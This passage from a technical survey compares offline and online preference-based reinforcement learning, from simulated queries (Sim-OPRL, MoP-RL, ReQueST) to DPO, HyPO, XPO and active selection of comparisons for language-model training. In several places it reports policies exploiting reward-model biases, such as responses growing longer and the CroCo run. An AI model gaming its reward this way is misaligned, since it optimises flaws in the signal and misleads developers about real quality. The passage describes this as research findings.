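Pace and colleagues removed parts of Sim-OPRL one at a time in the star problem. Performance fell when the final policy maximised the estimated reward without pessimism. It also fell when they kept that pessimism but simulated the candidates in the best-fitting transition model, which amounts to moving an online method into a simulator unchanged. Performance was also worse when they compared any two candidates instead of the two with the most uncertain preference. These results come from one tiny problem designed to contain a badly recorded state, so they show that pessimism can matter but not how much it would matter in a hospital.

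With more recorded trajectories, both Sim-OPRL and OPRL needed fewer answers in the star problem, as the bound predicts. Recordings of better behaviour also helped, up to a point. When all the recordings came from an optimal policy, they repeated one sequence of states and actions, so the models learned little about anything else. The transition and reward models were most accurate with recordings of intermediate quality, because these were the most varied. But the most accurate models did not always produce the best policy, since accuracy matters most in the states that a good policy visits.

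HalfCheetah gave a similar picture with three sets of recordings:

| Recordings | OPRL, score after 30 answers | Sim-OPRL, score after 30 answers | OPRL, answers to reach a gap of 20 | Sim-OPRL, answers to reach a gap of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 47 ± 10 | 49 ± 9 | 71 ± 8 | 50 ± 10 |
| Medium | 63 ± 6 | 69 ± 7 | 49 ± 6 | 36 ± 8 |
| Medium and expert | 72 ± 6 | 80 ± 6 | 45 ± 6 | 30 ± 8 |

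After 30 answers, the intervals for the two methods overlap in every row, and with random recordings the scores are almost equal. A project that can collect only 30 answers and has poor recordings would therefore gain little from simulating its queries on this task.

### MoP-RL: a simulator with live exploration

Liu, Datta and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models*, had already shown trajectories from a learned simulator to an annotator. (This group is separate from Liu, Shi and Sun.) Their method, MoP-RL, first collects 1,000 to 5,000 trajectories by exploring the environment, then fits a transition model to them.

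MoP-RL then chooses actions with the cross-entropy method. The planner samples many sequences of actions, predicts where each would lead, and scores them with the current reward model plus a bonus for unfamiliar states. It keeps the best sequences, samples new ones around them, and repeats this a few times before the robot carries out the first action. Because plans improve from round to round, MoP-RL saves some that would otherwise be discarded from every round, so that it has both poor and good plans to compare. It then asks for preferences between the pairs with the highest expected information gain.

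Pace and colleagues classify MoP-RL as not offline because it collects its own data for the simulator and keeps acting in the environment between queries. The pseudocode does not retrain the transition model during the query phase, so the live actions mainly provide new starting points for planning. An offline version seems possible, using recorded data for the simulator and recorded states as starting points. It would need some form of pessimism, which MoP-RL lacks.

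Liu and colleagues compared MoP-RL with PEBBLE, a preference-based method that learns from live interaction without a transition model. In a simple maze, with 60 queries each, MoP-RL succeeded every time after 30 training trajectories and PEBBLE after 200. But before that training, MoP-RL had used 1,000 trajectories to learn the transitions, and PEBBLE had used 150 for initial exploration. For one user, MoP-RL therefore used 1,030 trajectories in total and PEBBLE 350. Liu and colleagues argue that several users can share one simulator. If PEBBLE's users could also share its initial exploration, the two methods would need the same number of trajectories for five users.

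Two demonstrations reduced MoP-RL's training trajectories in the maze from 30 to 18 or fewer. MoP-RL trained a policy to imitate the demonstrations and ran it in the simulator with different amounts of random noise. This produced many comparisons without asking anyone, on the assumption that less noise meant better behaviour.

### Related methods and generated video

*LEASE* (2024) also simulates trajectories in a transition model learned from a fixed dataset. Its learned reward model can label pairs of these trajectories, which reduces the number of human labels needed but repeats any mistakes in the reward model. *Fine-tuning Behavioral Cloning Policies with Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses offline data to build a confidence set of policies, then runs policies from that set in the live environment and asks an expert to compare them. Like PbOP, it adds a bonus for uncertain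 transitions. Because it explores the live environment, it is better suited to a robot that can be tested carefully than to a hospital where trials are impossible.

World models, learned simulators that often produce video, could make simulated queries much easier to watch. Two works from 2026 collect preferences between such videos for other purposes. *WorldReward* (2026) generates 50,000 pairs by giving two world models the same conditions, so each comparison is about which simulator did better. *WorldPhy* (2026) uses annotators' preferences between robot videos from world models, with a "no preference" option, to test a model that scores how physically plausible the videos are. Such scores could help filter out impossible videos before anyone judges the behaviour. Both videos in a query about behaviour should come from the same simulator; otherwise, an annotator may choose the more realistic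 picture over the better action.

### Can people judge simulated trajectories?

In the experiments on Sim-OPRL and MoP-RL, programs answered the queries using the true reward function. MoP-RL's program skipped pairs that were nearly equal, but a trajectory's strange appearance could not affect either program's answers.

Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, treat comprehensibility as part of choosing a query. Their method, ReQueST, builds a trajectory that maximises

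(how informative the trajectory is) + λ · log(its probability under the learned simulator).

With λ at zero, the trajectory may jump between states in ways that no action could cause, and the user may not understand it. A large λ keeps the trajectory realistic but excludes unusual situations. In a car-racing game, queries restricted to what the simulator allowed worked best. In a navigation task, λ had to be low because the researchers had put a trap far from where training began, and realistic trajectories rarely reached it. These users were simulated as well, so the results do not measure how often real people would be confused.

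Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, tested ReQueST with real contractors. Twenty people spent 160 hours exploring a three-dimensional arena, and the researchers trained a video simulator on the results. In each of two rounds, one contractor then watched short simulated clips and drew curves rating each moment, for a total of 700 curves in ten hours. The resulting agent collected two of three apples on average, compared with one for random actions. An ordinary reinforcement-learning agent collected all three, but only after falling off the edge more than 900 times.

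People can therefore give useful feedback on simulated video, at least when they only have to judge the distance to an apple or an edge. Simpler feedback, in which contractors labelled moments as good, unsafe or neutral, worked much worse. The agent barely collected one apple, because only about ten of the first 500 clips showed an apple being eaten. Neither form of feedback was a pairwise choice, so the experiment does not show how many of those the agent would have needed. A simulated sepsis patient would also be harder to judge than a video, because the clinician would see a table of vital signs and need medical knowledge to notice an impossible change.

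### When the simulator is wrong

In the sepsis task, drugs that raise blood pressure push a normal reading too high with probability 0.7 in most patients and 0.9 in diabetics. Suppose a simulator fitted to very few diabetics uses 0.7 for everyone. It will too often generate trajectories in which a diabetic's pressure stays normal on the drug, and the clinician will rightly prefer them. The reward model still learns correctly that normal pressure is better than high pressure. But a policy planned with this simulator will give the drug to diabetics too readily, and further answers from the clinician cannot correct the simulator's error.

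This separation depends on the clinician judging only what the trajectory shows. If she ranks it lower because she knows such a patient would soon deteriorate, her answer mixes the reward with her expectations about the transitions. A reward model fitted to that answer may penalise a harmless state.

Pessimism offers some protection, but the program can only penalise errors on which its transition models disagree. If all five learn the same wrong probability from the same records, it applies no penalty. Some errors come from missing information. Rahtz and colleagues found that their simulator placed dangerous blocks in arbitrary positions when they were out of view at the start of an episode. They avoided this by starting the agent where it could see the blocks, but a hospital can't do the equivalent if it never recorded the relevant symptom. They also write that their simulators did not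 stay coherent for a whole episode or match the real environment closely enough to check an agent's safety, so the agent still had to be tested there.

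## Fixed and freshly sampled responses in language-model training

Language-model training avoids the simulator errors that limit Sim-OPRL, because the transitions are known: each new token is added to the existing text. A developer can have the model produce exactly the responses that users would see. Given a set of prompts, the developer only needs to collect people's preferences between those responses.

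"Offline" has a narrower meaning in language-model training than in control problems. An offline method learns from pairs that developers labelled before training began. In an online method, the model writes new responses during training, and each receives a score or preference. This feedback can come from people, but usually comes from a reward model fitted earlier to a fixed set of human answers. Researchers call both arrangements "online", although only feedback from people during training adds new information about what people want.

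### From the shared objective to DPO

Both kinds of method usually start from the same objective:

J(π) = average reward of π's responses − β · KL(π‖π_ref).

The reference policy π_ref is normally the model after supervised fine-tuning on example answers. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over responses y that π gives to prompts x. It measures how far the policy has moved from the reference, and a larger β penalizes that movement more.

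Standard RLHF first fits a reward model to the labelled pairs. The policy then generates responses to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as PPO makes the high-scoring responses more likely while applying the KL penalty. These last three steps repeat thousands of times, with new responses each time.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, needs neither the reward model nor the new responses. For any reward function r, the policy with the highest J is

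π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

The last term is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels when we subtract the rewards of two responses. Substituting the difference into the Bradley-Terry model gives

P(A preferred to B) = σ( β log(π(A)/π_ref(A)) − β log(π(B)/π_ref(B)) ).

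DPO trains the policy to maximise the probability of the recorded answers under this formula. Each training step needs only the probabilities that the policy and the reference assign to two recorded responses.

If annotators prefer A to B two thirds of the time and the reference model gives both the same probability, the target policy for DPO with β = 1 produces A twice as often as B. With β = 0.1, the same preferences imply a ratio of 1,024 to 1. Standard RLHF has the same target ratios, and for a while many researchers treated the two methods as equivalent.

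### Two policies with the same loss

The equivalence does not hold for responses that nobody compared. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, annotators compared only A with B, and the fitted ratio is 2 to 1. The reference gives C a probability of 1%.

| | A | B | C | Ratio of A to B | KL from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.495 | 0.495 | 0.01 | 1 to 1 | 0 |
| Policy P | 0.66 | 0.33 | 0.01 | 2 to 1 | 0.06 |
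| Policy Q | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.97 | 2 to 1 | 4.33 |

Policies P and Q have the same DPO loss because the loss contains only the ratio of A's probability to B's. But Q answers with C 97% of the time, and C could be anything from a better answer to gibberish. The KL penalty in the original objective would distinguish the two policies, but DPO applies it only through the recorded responses.

Standard RLHF computes the penalty on responses sampled from the policy being trained. Suppose β is 1 and the reward model scores A at 0.69 and B at 0. Q then has a higher value of J than P only if the reward model scores C above about 4.9, which would mean that C beats A nearly 99% of the time. If it scores C the same as B, the best policy is almost exactly P. The penalty protects less as β falls. With β = 0.1, a score of 0.91 for C is enough to put Q ahead of P, and a reward model trained without any comparisons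 involving C could easily make an error of that size.

DPO often lowers the probability of both the preferred and the rejected response, so other responses must gain. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) explains when this helps, using three responses with features (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1). The policy's log-probabilities are linear in these features and initially equal. If annotators prefer the middle response to the first by 2 to 1, the fitted policy gives the three responses probabilities of 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7. Both recorded responses fall below their initial 1/3, and the unseen third response gains. This is the right outcome if people do prefer the third response to the other two. Without such shared features, DPO can just as well raise the probability of a bad response.

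### Global and local coverage

Song and colleagues turn the difference into a theorem about coverage. Global coverage requires a constant C_glo such that

π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ≤ C_glo for every response, prompt and policy in the class.

If the DPO policy's implied reward has a mean squared error of ε on responses from the reference, the gap in J is at most of order C_glo·√ε. Without global coverage, some policies fit the recorded rewards to the same accuracy but have a J of minus infinity. In the example, Q would have a J of minus infinity if the reference gave C a probability of exactly zero.

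Global coverage is a severe requirement. If the class contains every possible policy, it includes one that always gives the reference's least likely response, so C_glo cannot be smaller than the number of possible responses. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and responses of 50 tokens, that number is about 10²²⁵. Real networks cannot represent every policy, but nobody knows how much this lowers C_glo.

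Standard RLHF needs only local coverage, which bounds the same ratio for policies within a certain KL of the reference. Its trained policy stays that close because its J under the learned reward is at least as high as the reference's, and the reference's KL penalty is zero. If the reward model's scores lie between −R′ and R′, moving away from the reference can raise the expected score by at most 2R′, so the KL is at most 2R′/β. The gap in J is then at most of order C_local·√ε.

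A small KL still permits a large ratio on rare responses, so C_local may itself be enormous, which weakens the contrast. With scores between −1 and 1 and β = 0.1, the trained policy can make a response up to e²⁰, or about 485 million, times as likely as the reference does. The contrast also depends on the scores being bounded. Song and colleagues acknowledge that RLHF would fail on the same example if the reward model could give C an unlimited score. Developers do clip or normalise rewards, but nothing comparable limits the rewards implied by a DPO policy. The kind of pessimism used in FREEHAND can work with data that covers only one good policy, but Song and colleagues regard it as computationally intractable for language models.

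Their practical remedy is Hybrid Preference Optimization (HyPO), which trains on the recorded pairs with the DPO loss. At each step, it also samples responses from the current policy and uses them to estimate the KL penalty directly. These new responses need no labels. In the example, this penalty would be about 77 times as large for Q as for P.

HyPO outperformed DPO at summarising Reddit posts, with Pythia models and GPT-4 as the judge. At 1.4 billion parameters, it raised the win rate from 42.2% to 46.4% and reduced KL from the reference from 45 to 27. At 2.8 billion, the win rate rose from 44.4% to 50.5% and KL fell from 69 to 49. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of open-ended instructions, Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 26.0 before training, 28.4 after DPO and 30.7 after HyPO. HyPO's win rates on summaries were still below published results for PPO, so controlling the KL closes only part of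 the gap between DPO and PPO.

### Collecting preferences as the model changes

HyPO can keep the policy from drifting towards C, but determining whether C is any good requires comparing it with another response. Iterative DPO collects such comparisons in rounds. In each round, the current model writes two or more responses to each prompt, an annotator or a preference model ranks them, and the developer trains the model on the new pairs. Fully online DPO does the same at every training step.

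Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2024) combine new pairs with old ones in *Hybrid Preference Optimization for Alignment*. Their method, HPO, has the same full name as HyPO but is a different algorithm. In each round, HPO labels one new pair, draws a fixed number of pairs from the stored dataset, and trains on these and all the new pairs so far. The old comparisons reduce the number of new answers needed, which matters because live labelling requires annotators to be available whenever the model has changed. Bose and colleagues prove that HPO can beat lower bounds for purely offline and purely online learning when transitions and rewards are linear in known features.

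Sampling from the current model leaves exploration to chance. Policy P would include C in about one pair in fifty, often enough to explore it. If C had a probability of one in a million, P would almost never generate it, however good it was.

XPO, the method proposed in *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (2024), adds a term to the DPO loss that lowers the probability of responses drawn from the reference. This pushes the policy toward responses that the reference seldom gives, as far as the recorded preferences allow. The term is a form of optimism. At the optimum, β log(π/π_ref) equals a response's reward minus the value of the best policy, so lowering it for typical reference responses amounts to assuming that the best policy is much better than the reference. Under its assumptions, XPO's gap shrinks like 1/√T, where T is the number of preference labels.

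In experiments with a Llama-3-8B model, XPO scored higher on chat benchmarks than iterative DPO with the same set-up. XPO compared two responses at a time, and it performed about as well as a model trained on four times as much data, where each pair was the best and worst of eight responses. A preference model judged all the responses.

### Which opponent to sample

XPO's bound still grows exponentially with the reward range. Chen and colleagues avoid this growth by replacing in stages the policy that supplies the second response in each pair, called the opponent. To see why the opponent matters, suppose the best response has a reward of 10 and the current policy's response has a reward of 5.

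| Opponent's reward | Best response wins | Current response wins | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 99.3% | 50% | 49 points |
| 0 | 99.995% | 99.3% | 0.7 points |

Even a large improvement barely changes the win rate against the weaker opponent. Chen and colleagues prove that if a response is at most one point better than its opponent, its shortfall in reward is at most 20·R_max times its shortfall in win rate, where R_max is the reward range. This factor grows linearly, not exponentially, with the range.

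Their algorithm, SE-POPO, uses the policy trained in one stage as the opponent for the next. Its exploration bonus is the predicted win rate against the current opponent, whereas earlier methods based theirs on reward. Adding the bonus requires a one-line code change to the DPO loss. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes a later line of work that also measures regret in preferences to avoid the exponential factor.

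### Is deliberate exploration necessary?

In *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025; not the Wu of Wu and Sun) argue that the KL penalty makes exploration bonuses unnecessary. In each round, their algorithm draws one response from the current policy and one from the reference policy, collects a preference between them, and refits the reward model by maximum likelihood. The next policy is the best one under the fitted reward model, with no optimistic or pessimistic adjustment.

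Their regret bound is of order exp(1/β)·d·log(T), where d is the Eluder dimension and the logarithm also contains the size of the reward class. The dependence on T is much better than the √T of ordinary online learning. For a million rounds, log(T) is about 14 and √T is 1,000. Two properties of the penalised objective make this possible:

- If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the best policy makes no response more than exp(1/β) times as likely as the reference does. Sampling from the reference therefore already covers everything the best policy would do, though perhaps thinly.
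- Near the optimum, a small error in the reward costs an amount proportional to its square. Squared errors shrink like 1/t after t rounds, and adding 1/t over T rounds gives about log(T).

The same algorithm also works without a Bradley-Terry reward, for example when preferences form a cycle. It then searches for the policy that does best against its strongest opponent, with a KL penalty on both sides. Earlier bounds for that case grew with √T.

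The factor exp(1/β) weakens the guarantee sharply when β is small, since it rises from 2.7 at β = 1 to about 22,000 at β = 0.1. For a fixed dataset, the number of comparisons that guarantees a gap of ε contains the factor (6/β)·exp(2/β + 1), which is about 121 at β = 1 and 79 billion at β = 0.1. Wu and colleagues' simulations used only β = 1, with six possible responses to each prompt. In these simulations, greedy sampling learned at about the same rate as optimistic methods, with slightly higher total regret.

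The result also depends on what counts as success. If a correct answer has a probability of one in a million under the reference, the best penalised policy with β = 0.1 raises that probability to at most about 2%. A greedy algorithm can match that policy and still rarely give the correct answer. Exploration bonuses are more useful when the aim is to find answers that the reference almost never gives, but the penalty may then be too strong.

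Wu and colleagues draw the second response from the reference model, which Chen and colleagues warn against. But in Wu and colleagues' setting, rewards lie between 0 and 1, so no response beats another more than 73% of the time and comparisons never become lopsided. The two results apply to different problems, and questions with a single right answer look more like the problem Chen and colleagues studied.

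### When the models cannot represent the truth

Most of these theorems assume that the reward class contains the true reward. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens with unlimited data when the reward model or the policy is too limited.

| | Reward class contains the true reward | Reward class is too small |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy class contains the best policy** | RLHF and DPO both find it | DPO finds it; RLHF may not |
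| **Policy class is too small** | RLHF finds the best available policy; DPO may not, even online | Either may win; if the classes match, RLHF and offline DPO tie, and online DPO can beat both |

When the policy class is too small, RLHF still chooses the available policy with the highest J, whereas DPO chooses the one whose implied rewards best predict the recorded answers, which may be a different policy. Shi and colleagues show that fresh sampling doesn't always fix this, even with a sampler designed to bring online DPO close to the true objective. When the reward class is too small, RLHF optimises the wrong reward, while DPO avoids this error because it doesn't use a separate reward model.

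InstructGPT's policy was much larger than its reward model, with 175 billion parameters to 6 billion, but Shi and colleagues argue that a policy also has the harder task. A reward model scores a finished response, but a policy has to choose the first token before the rest exists, and to choose well it must encode the value of all the likely continuations. DPO therefore has to learn a more complicated function from the same answers.

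To show the effect of this, Shi and colleagues construct a task with two-token responses in which only k of d features affect the reward of the first token. A reward model that exploits this sparsity has a squared error of order k·log(d)/n after n comparisons, against d/n for DPO. The reduction in error may be small in practice. They cite a measurement that 4.2% to 7.5% of features mattered in one fine-tuned reward model. With 4,096 features, these rates imply a reduction by a factor of only 1.6 to 2.9, ignoring constants. The k·log(d)/n rate also assumes an estimator that directly limits the number of features, which is generally hard to compute. The guaranteed rate for the computationally efficient alternative is √(k·log(d)/n), which is no better than d/n at the sample sizes for which the lower bound on DPO's error holds.

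Their experiments with GPT-2-large (774 million parameters) agree with the theory. RLHF did better when they froze half of the policy's layers and used a perfect reward model. DPO did better when they trained only the last block and output layer of the reward model. In tests with 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, a separately trained reward model was more accurate than the reward implied by DPO when data was scarce. Another model supplied the "true" reward for training and evaluating the policies, which made the comparison clean but left out human inconsistency.

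### What controlled comparisons found

By 2024, several studies had found that online methods outperformed offline ones. According to Song and colleagues, Tang and colleagues tested a range of other explanations before attributing the difference to on-policy sampling, and Xu and colleagues found that PPO performed better than DPO. Tajwar and colleagues favoured combining on-policy sampling with a contrastive loss like DPO's.

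In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) varied how fresh the responses were while keeping the source of the labels the same. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO, and every s training steps they updated the copy of the model that writes the responses. Training is fully online when s = 1 and offline when the original model writes all the responses. They also tested group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an online method that samples several responses to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

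For mathematics, a program checked each final answer against the known solution. The instructions came from real conversations with ChatGPT. A fixed reward model, Athene-RM-8B, scored the responses to them, and DPO trained on the best and worst response in each group. The last two columns show scores on two benchmarks of open-ended instructions, where versions of GPT-4 judged the responses.

| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath | AMC23 | AlpacaEval 2.0 | ArenaHard |
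|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 33.9 | 23.7 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 28.8 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| DPO, s = 100 | 58.9 | 39.3 | 35.1 | – | – |
| DPO, s = 10 | 57.2 | 39.4 | 31.4 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| DPO, s = 5 | – | – | – | 78.7 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO, s = 1 | 58.7 | 39.6 | 32.9 | 83.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 33.6 | 75.2 | 54.3 |

Offline DPO improved Math500 scores a little over half as much as online DPO did. Online DPO worked as well when the model generating the responses was refreshed every 100 steps as when it was refreshed every step. The differences on AMC23 are uncertain, with standard errors of about 5 points.

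The instruction scores need more caution because the training reward came from a model with its own biases. Responses grew longer during online training, which Lanchantin and colleagues attribute to the reward model's preference for length. They selected checkpoints by a length-adjusted reward to limit the effect. Online training on instructions alone greatly improved chat benchmark scores but reduced the Math500 score from 47.4 to 35.0. Training on instructions and math together avoided this loss.

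Model size can change which training method performs best. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026), a model with 0.5 billion parameters trained with a variant of GRPO solved 32.5% of school mathematics problems, slightly fewer than with the best offline methods, and used 46 times the compute. With 1.5 billion parameters, the GRPO variant reached 58.0%, compared with 54.4% for supervised fine-tuning and about 50% for DPO. The paper's explanation is that the larger model already produced enough correct solutions to learn from. A model that almost never succeeds learns little from online training, because all its attempts receive the same score. On general reasoning tests, the methods' average scores at 1.5 billion parameters differed by less than half a point.

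*CroCo* (2026) found that offline DPO outperformed online DPO on Danish tasks with EuroLLM-9B, though both effects were small. Offline DPO improved the average score by about 0.6 and kept the gain, while online DPO stayed within 0.2 of the starting point and fluctuated much more. The paper attributes the online result to the external reward model, whose biases the policy learned to exploit as it trained on its own scored responses. That cannot be the whole explanation, because Lanchantin and colleagues also used an external reward model for instructions and saw large gains. The reward model's accuracy on the task probably matters more than where it came from.

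None of these models had more than nine billion parameters, so it is still unclear how large the online advantage is in much larger models. The evidence that an advantage exists is strongest for tasks where a program can check the answers, such as mathematics.

### New responses with old labels

In most of these experiments, no person judged the new responses, which limits what "online" training can correct. Suppose a reward model fitted to comparisons of response A with response B wrongly gives a third response, C, a high score. However often the policy generates C, the reward model will give it the same high score. A few human comparisons of C with A would expose the mistake.

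| Method | Responses used in training | Source of labels or scores | Can training reveal that C is bad? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Recorded | Old human answers | No |
| HyPO | Recorded, plus new unlabelled ones | Old human answers | No, but the penalty discourages a move to C |
| PPO, GRPO or online DPO with a fixed reward model | New | Reward model fitted to old answers | Only if the reward model already scores C correctly |
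| Online methods with a program that checks answers | New | Exact check | Yes, if correctness is what matters |
| Iterative or online DPO with annotators | New | New human answers | Yes |

Freshly sampled responses are useful even with an old reward model. They let the KL penalty act on what the policy actually generates, and they let the policy learn from good responses that the original model rarely produced. Both benefits depend on the reward model scoring those responses accurately.

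The guarantees for XPO, SE-POPO and greedy sampling assume that every new answer reflects the true preferences. But XPO's experiments used a preference model instead, so they tested how efficiently a policy can learn that model's preferences, not whether people would agree with them.

### When offline training is the better choice

Offline DPO needs far fewer computing resources because it generates no text during training and keeps no reward model in memory, whereas Lanchantin and colleagues set aside at least 8 of their 40 graphics processors for inference. If annotators have to label each new batch, the main drawback of fresh sampling may be the delay, because training has to stop until their labels arrive.

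Training on a fixed dataset can also be more stable, although DPO sometimes diverges there as well. In Lanchantin and colleagues' online runs on mathematics, the model's wording became much less varied, and under some settings its responses collapsed to a very short length. On instruction-following tasks, refreshing every 100 steps was too unstable to use. With a fixed dataset, a policy cannot repeatedly steer its own training data towards a reward model's mistakes.

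Finally, developers can reuse a fixed dataset to train several models or compare two training methods, because DPO's loss doesn't depend on which model wrote the responses. The human answers in the dataset become less informative as models improve, since two responses from an old model may both be worse than anything the new one writes. Periodically refreshing the responses is a reasonable compromise. In the mathematics experiment, this kept the full benefit of online training, and the model could write all the responses for the next 100 steps in parallel.

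## Choosing which prompts and responses to label

A language model can quickly produce more text than annotators can read. Ten thousand prompts with eight responses each make 280,000 pairs, and a project may have money for only 5,000 labels. With active learning, the project spends that money on the pairs whose labels are expected to help most. It could instead draw pairs at random, which takes almost no computation and often works just as well.

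Theorists describe the problem as a contextual dueling bandit. In each round, the learner picks two responses to a prompt (the context) and sees only which one wins. The versions differ in how much the learner controls. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries* (Ji, He and Gu, 2024), prompts arrive at random, and the learner picks the responses and decides whether to request a label. *Sample Efficient Preference Alignment in LLMs via Active Exploration* (Mehta and colleagues, 2023) lets the learner choose the prompt as well. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (Zhao and Jun, 2026) starts from a pool in which every prompt already has two responses, so the learner chooses only which pair to label.

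### What makes a comparison informative

Most selection rules build on Fisher information, which measures how precisely an answer determines an unknown quantity. If the first response wins with probability p, one answer gives p(1 − p) of information about the difference in reward. This is 0.25 for a pair with p = 0.5 and 0.09 for a pair with p = 0.9, so the second pair needs about 2.8 times as many answers for an equally precise estimate. p(1 − p) is also the slope of the logistic curve, and the smallest value of that slope determines κ.

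For a linear reward, a pair with feature difference z adds p(1 − p)zzᵀ to the information matrix. This is REGIME's matrix with each pair weighted by p(1 − p), and the weights can change which pair is chosen. A pair with p = 0.97 and a squared length of z of 4 contributes only 0.12, while one with p = 0.6 and a squared length of 1 contributes 0.24. Without the weights, the first pair would contribute four times as much as the second.

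A highly informative pair can still be useless, as in OPRIDE's four-action example. Suppose a prompt has four responses with rewards of 3, 2.5, −2 and −2, and the last two are in the wrong language. Comparing those two gives the maximum information, 0.25, slightly more than the 0.235 from comparing the first two. But if the reference model gives all four responses the same probability, the best KL-penalised policy with β = 1 produces the two bad ones less than 1% of the time in total, so the label barely changes the policy. It helps only if the bad responses share features with better ones.

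### Batch selection by D-optimal design

Schlaginhaufen and colleagues' batch method, which keeps adding the pair that most increases the determinant of the information matrix M, is a form of D-optimal design. The inputs are a pool of pairs, a feature vector for each and a budget, and the aim is to minimise the volume of the region where the true reward weights could lie. With the weights p(1 − p), each new pair multiplies the determinant by

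1 + p(1 − p)·zᵀM⁻¹z,

so a near-copy of a pair already in the batch scores low.

Zhao and Jun describe Mukherjee and colleagues' 2024 work as applying such designs to several kinds of feedback and fixing all the questions in advance. That suits bulk labelling, but researchers can't use early answers to shift the budget away from pairs where one response turns out to be clearly preferred.

The guarantees assume that the reward is linear in fixed features. According to Zhao and Jun, the error bound in this line of work is typically of order d/√T for d features and T answers, so an error of ε takes on the order of d²/ε² answers. Liu and colleagues list 768 features for small GPT-2 and 12,288 for GPT-3, so d² is about 590,000 and 151 million respectively, before dividing by ε².

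*Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models* (2024) introduces BAL-PM, which favours pairs about which the preference model is uncertain. It also maximises the entropy of the chosen prompts in feature space, so that they don't cluster around one topic. The paper labels in large batches because updating a language-model-sized system after every answer would take far too much computation.

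### Sequential selection by uncertainty

A sequential method refits the reward model as answers arrive and uses the new fit to choose the next question. *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* (Das, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) labels the pair with the largest zᵀM⁻¹z, and therefore the widest confidence interval. Unlike the D-optimal rule, this rule doesn't multiply by the candidate's own p(1 − p), so it may choose a pair whose winner is easy to predict. *Provably Efficient Online RLHF with One-Pass Reward Modeling* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2025) uses the same rule.

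Mehta and colleagues and Das and colleagues both bound the reward lost on the worst prompt, where the learned policy's response falls furthest short of the best one. *ActiveDPO* (2025) objects that the methods with guarantees either assume a linear reward, as the two above do, or don't use the language model itself to select data.

The algorithm of Ji and colleagues, Active Proximal Policy Optimization (APPO), also decides when not to ask. For each prompt it works as follows.

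1. Fit the reward weights to the pairs labelled so far.
2. Draw one response uniformly at random as a baseline.
3. For every possible response, estimate its advantage over the baseline and add a bonus for uncertainty. Pick the response with the highest total.
4. If the uncertainty about this pair is below a threshold Γ, use the pair without asking for a label and leave the policy unchanged.
5. Otherwise, replace the picked response with one drawn from the current policy, ask which of the two is better, and shift the policy towards responses with high totals in step 3.

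With high probability, APPO's regret is at most of order d²/Δ and its number of queries at most of order d²/Δ², however many prompts arrive. Δ is the smallest non-zero reward gap, over all prompts, between the best response and any other response to the same prompt. APPO queries only pairs with uncertainty above Γ, and the squared uncertainties of all queried pairs add up to at most about d, ignoring logarithms, so it makes at most about d/Γ² queries. Skipping a label is safe if Γ is about Δ/√d, which gives the d²/Δ² bound.

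An earlier algorithm by Sekhari and colleagues has a query bound larger by a factor of A³, where A is the number of possible responses. Removing that factor matters a great deal for language models, although the new algorithm still has to search over all the responses in step 3. The dependence on Δ is a bigger problem. With 10 features, d²/Δ² is 400 for a gap of 0.5 and a million for a gap of 0.01, and two phrasings of the same answer could easily be that close. The user must also know Δ in advance. Ji and colleagues suggest a grid search when it is unknown, but that may use up labels. Their stated bound also treats the slope of the preference curve as a constant. Including the slope in the proof appears to multiply the bound by κ², or about 22,600 for a reward range of 5.

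### Rules adapted to DPO

DPO has no separate reward model, so its selection rules usually use the policy's own probabilities. Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, propose two scores that need no change to the model or the training procedure. The first is predictive entropy, the average of −log π(y|x) over responses sampled for a prompt, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many answers. The second is the difference between the rewards that DPO implies for two responses. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, implement this method by keeping the prompts with the highest entropy and then labelling the pairs with the largest implied difference. The method is a heuristic, with no bound on the quality of the final policy.

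Preferring pairs with large differences is the opposite of what Fisher information recommends, but it makes sense as a way to find the policy's confident mistakes. The weight of a label in a DPO update is one minus the probability that the policy gave to that outcome. If the policy gives one response a 90% chance of winning, a label that agrees has a weight of 0.1 and one that disagrees has a weight of 0.9. When such predictions are right 90% of the time, the average weight is 0.18, compared with 0.5 for a predicted tie. The average for these confident predictions reaches 0.5 only if they are wrong half the time.

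Kveton and colleagues' 2025 method applies D-optimal design to DPO. According to Zhao and Jun, its guarantee is a worst-case bound on the error in the predicted log-odds of each comparison. Like other D-optimal methods, it relies on those log-odds being linear in its features.

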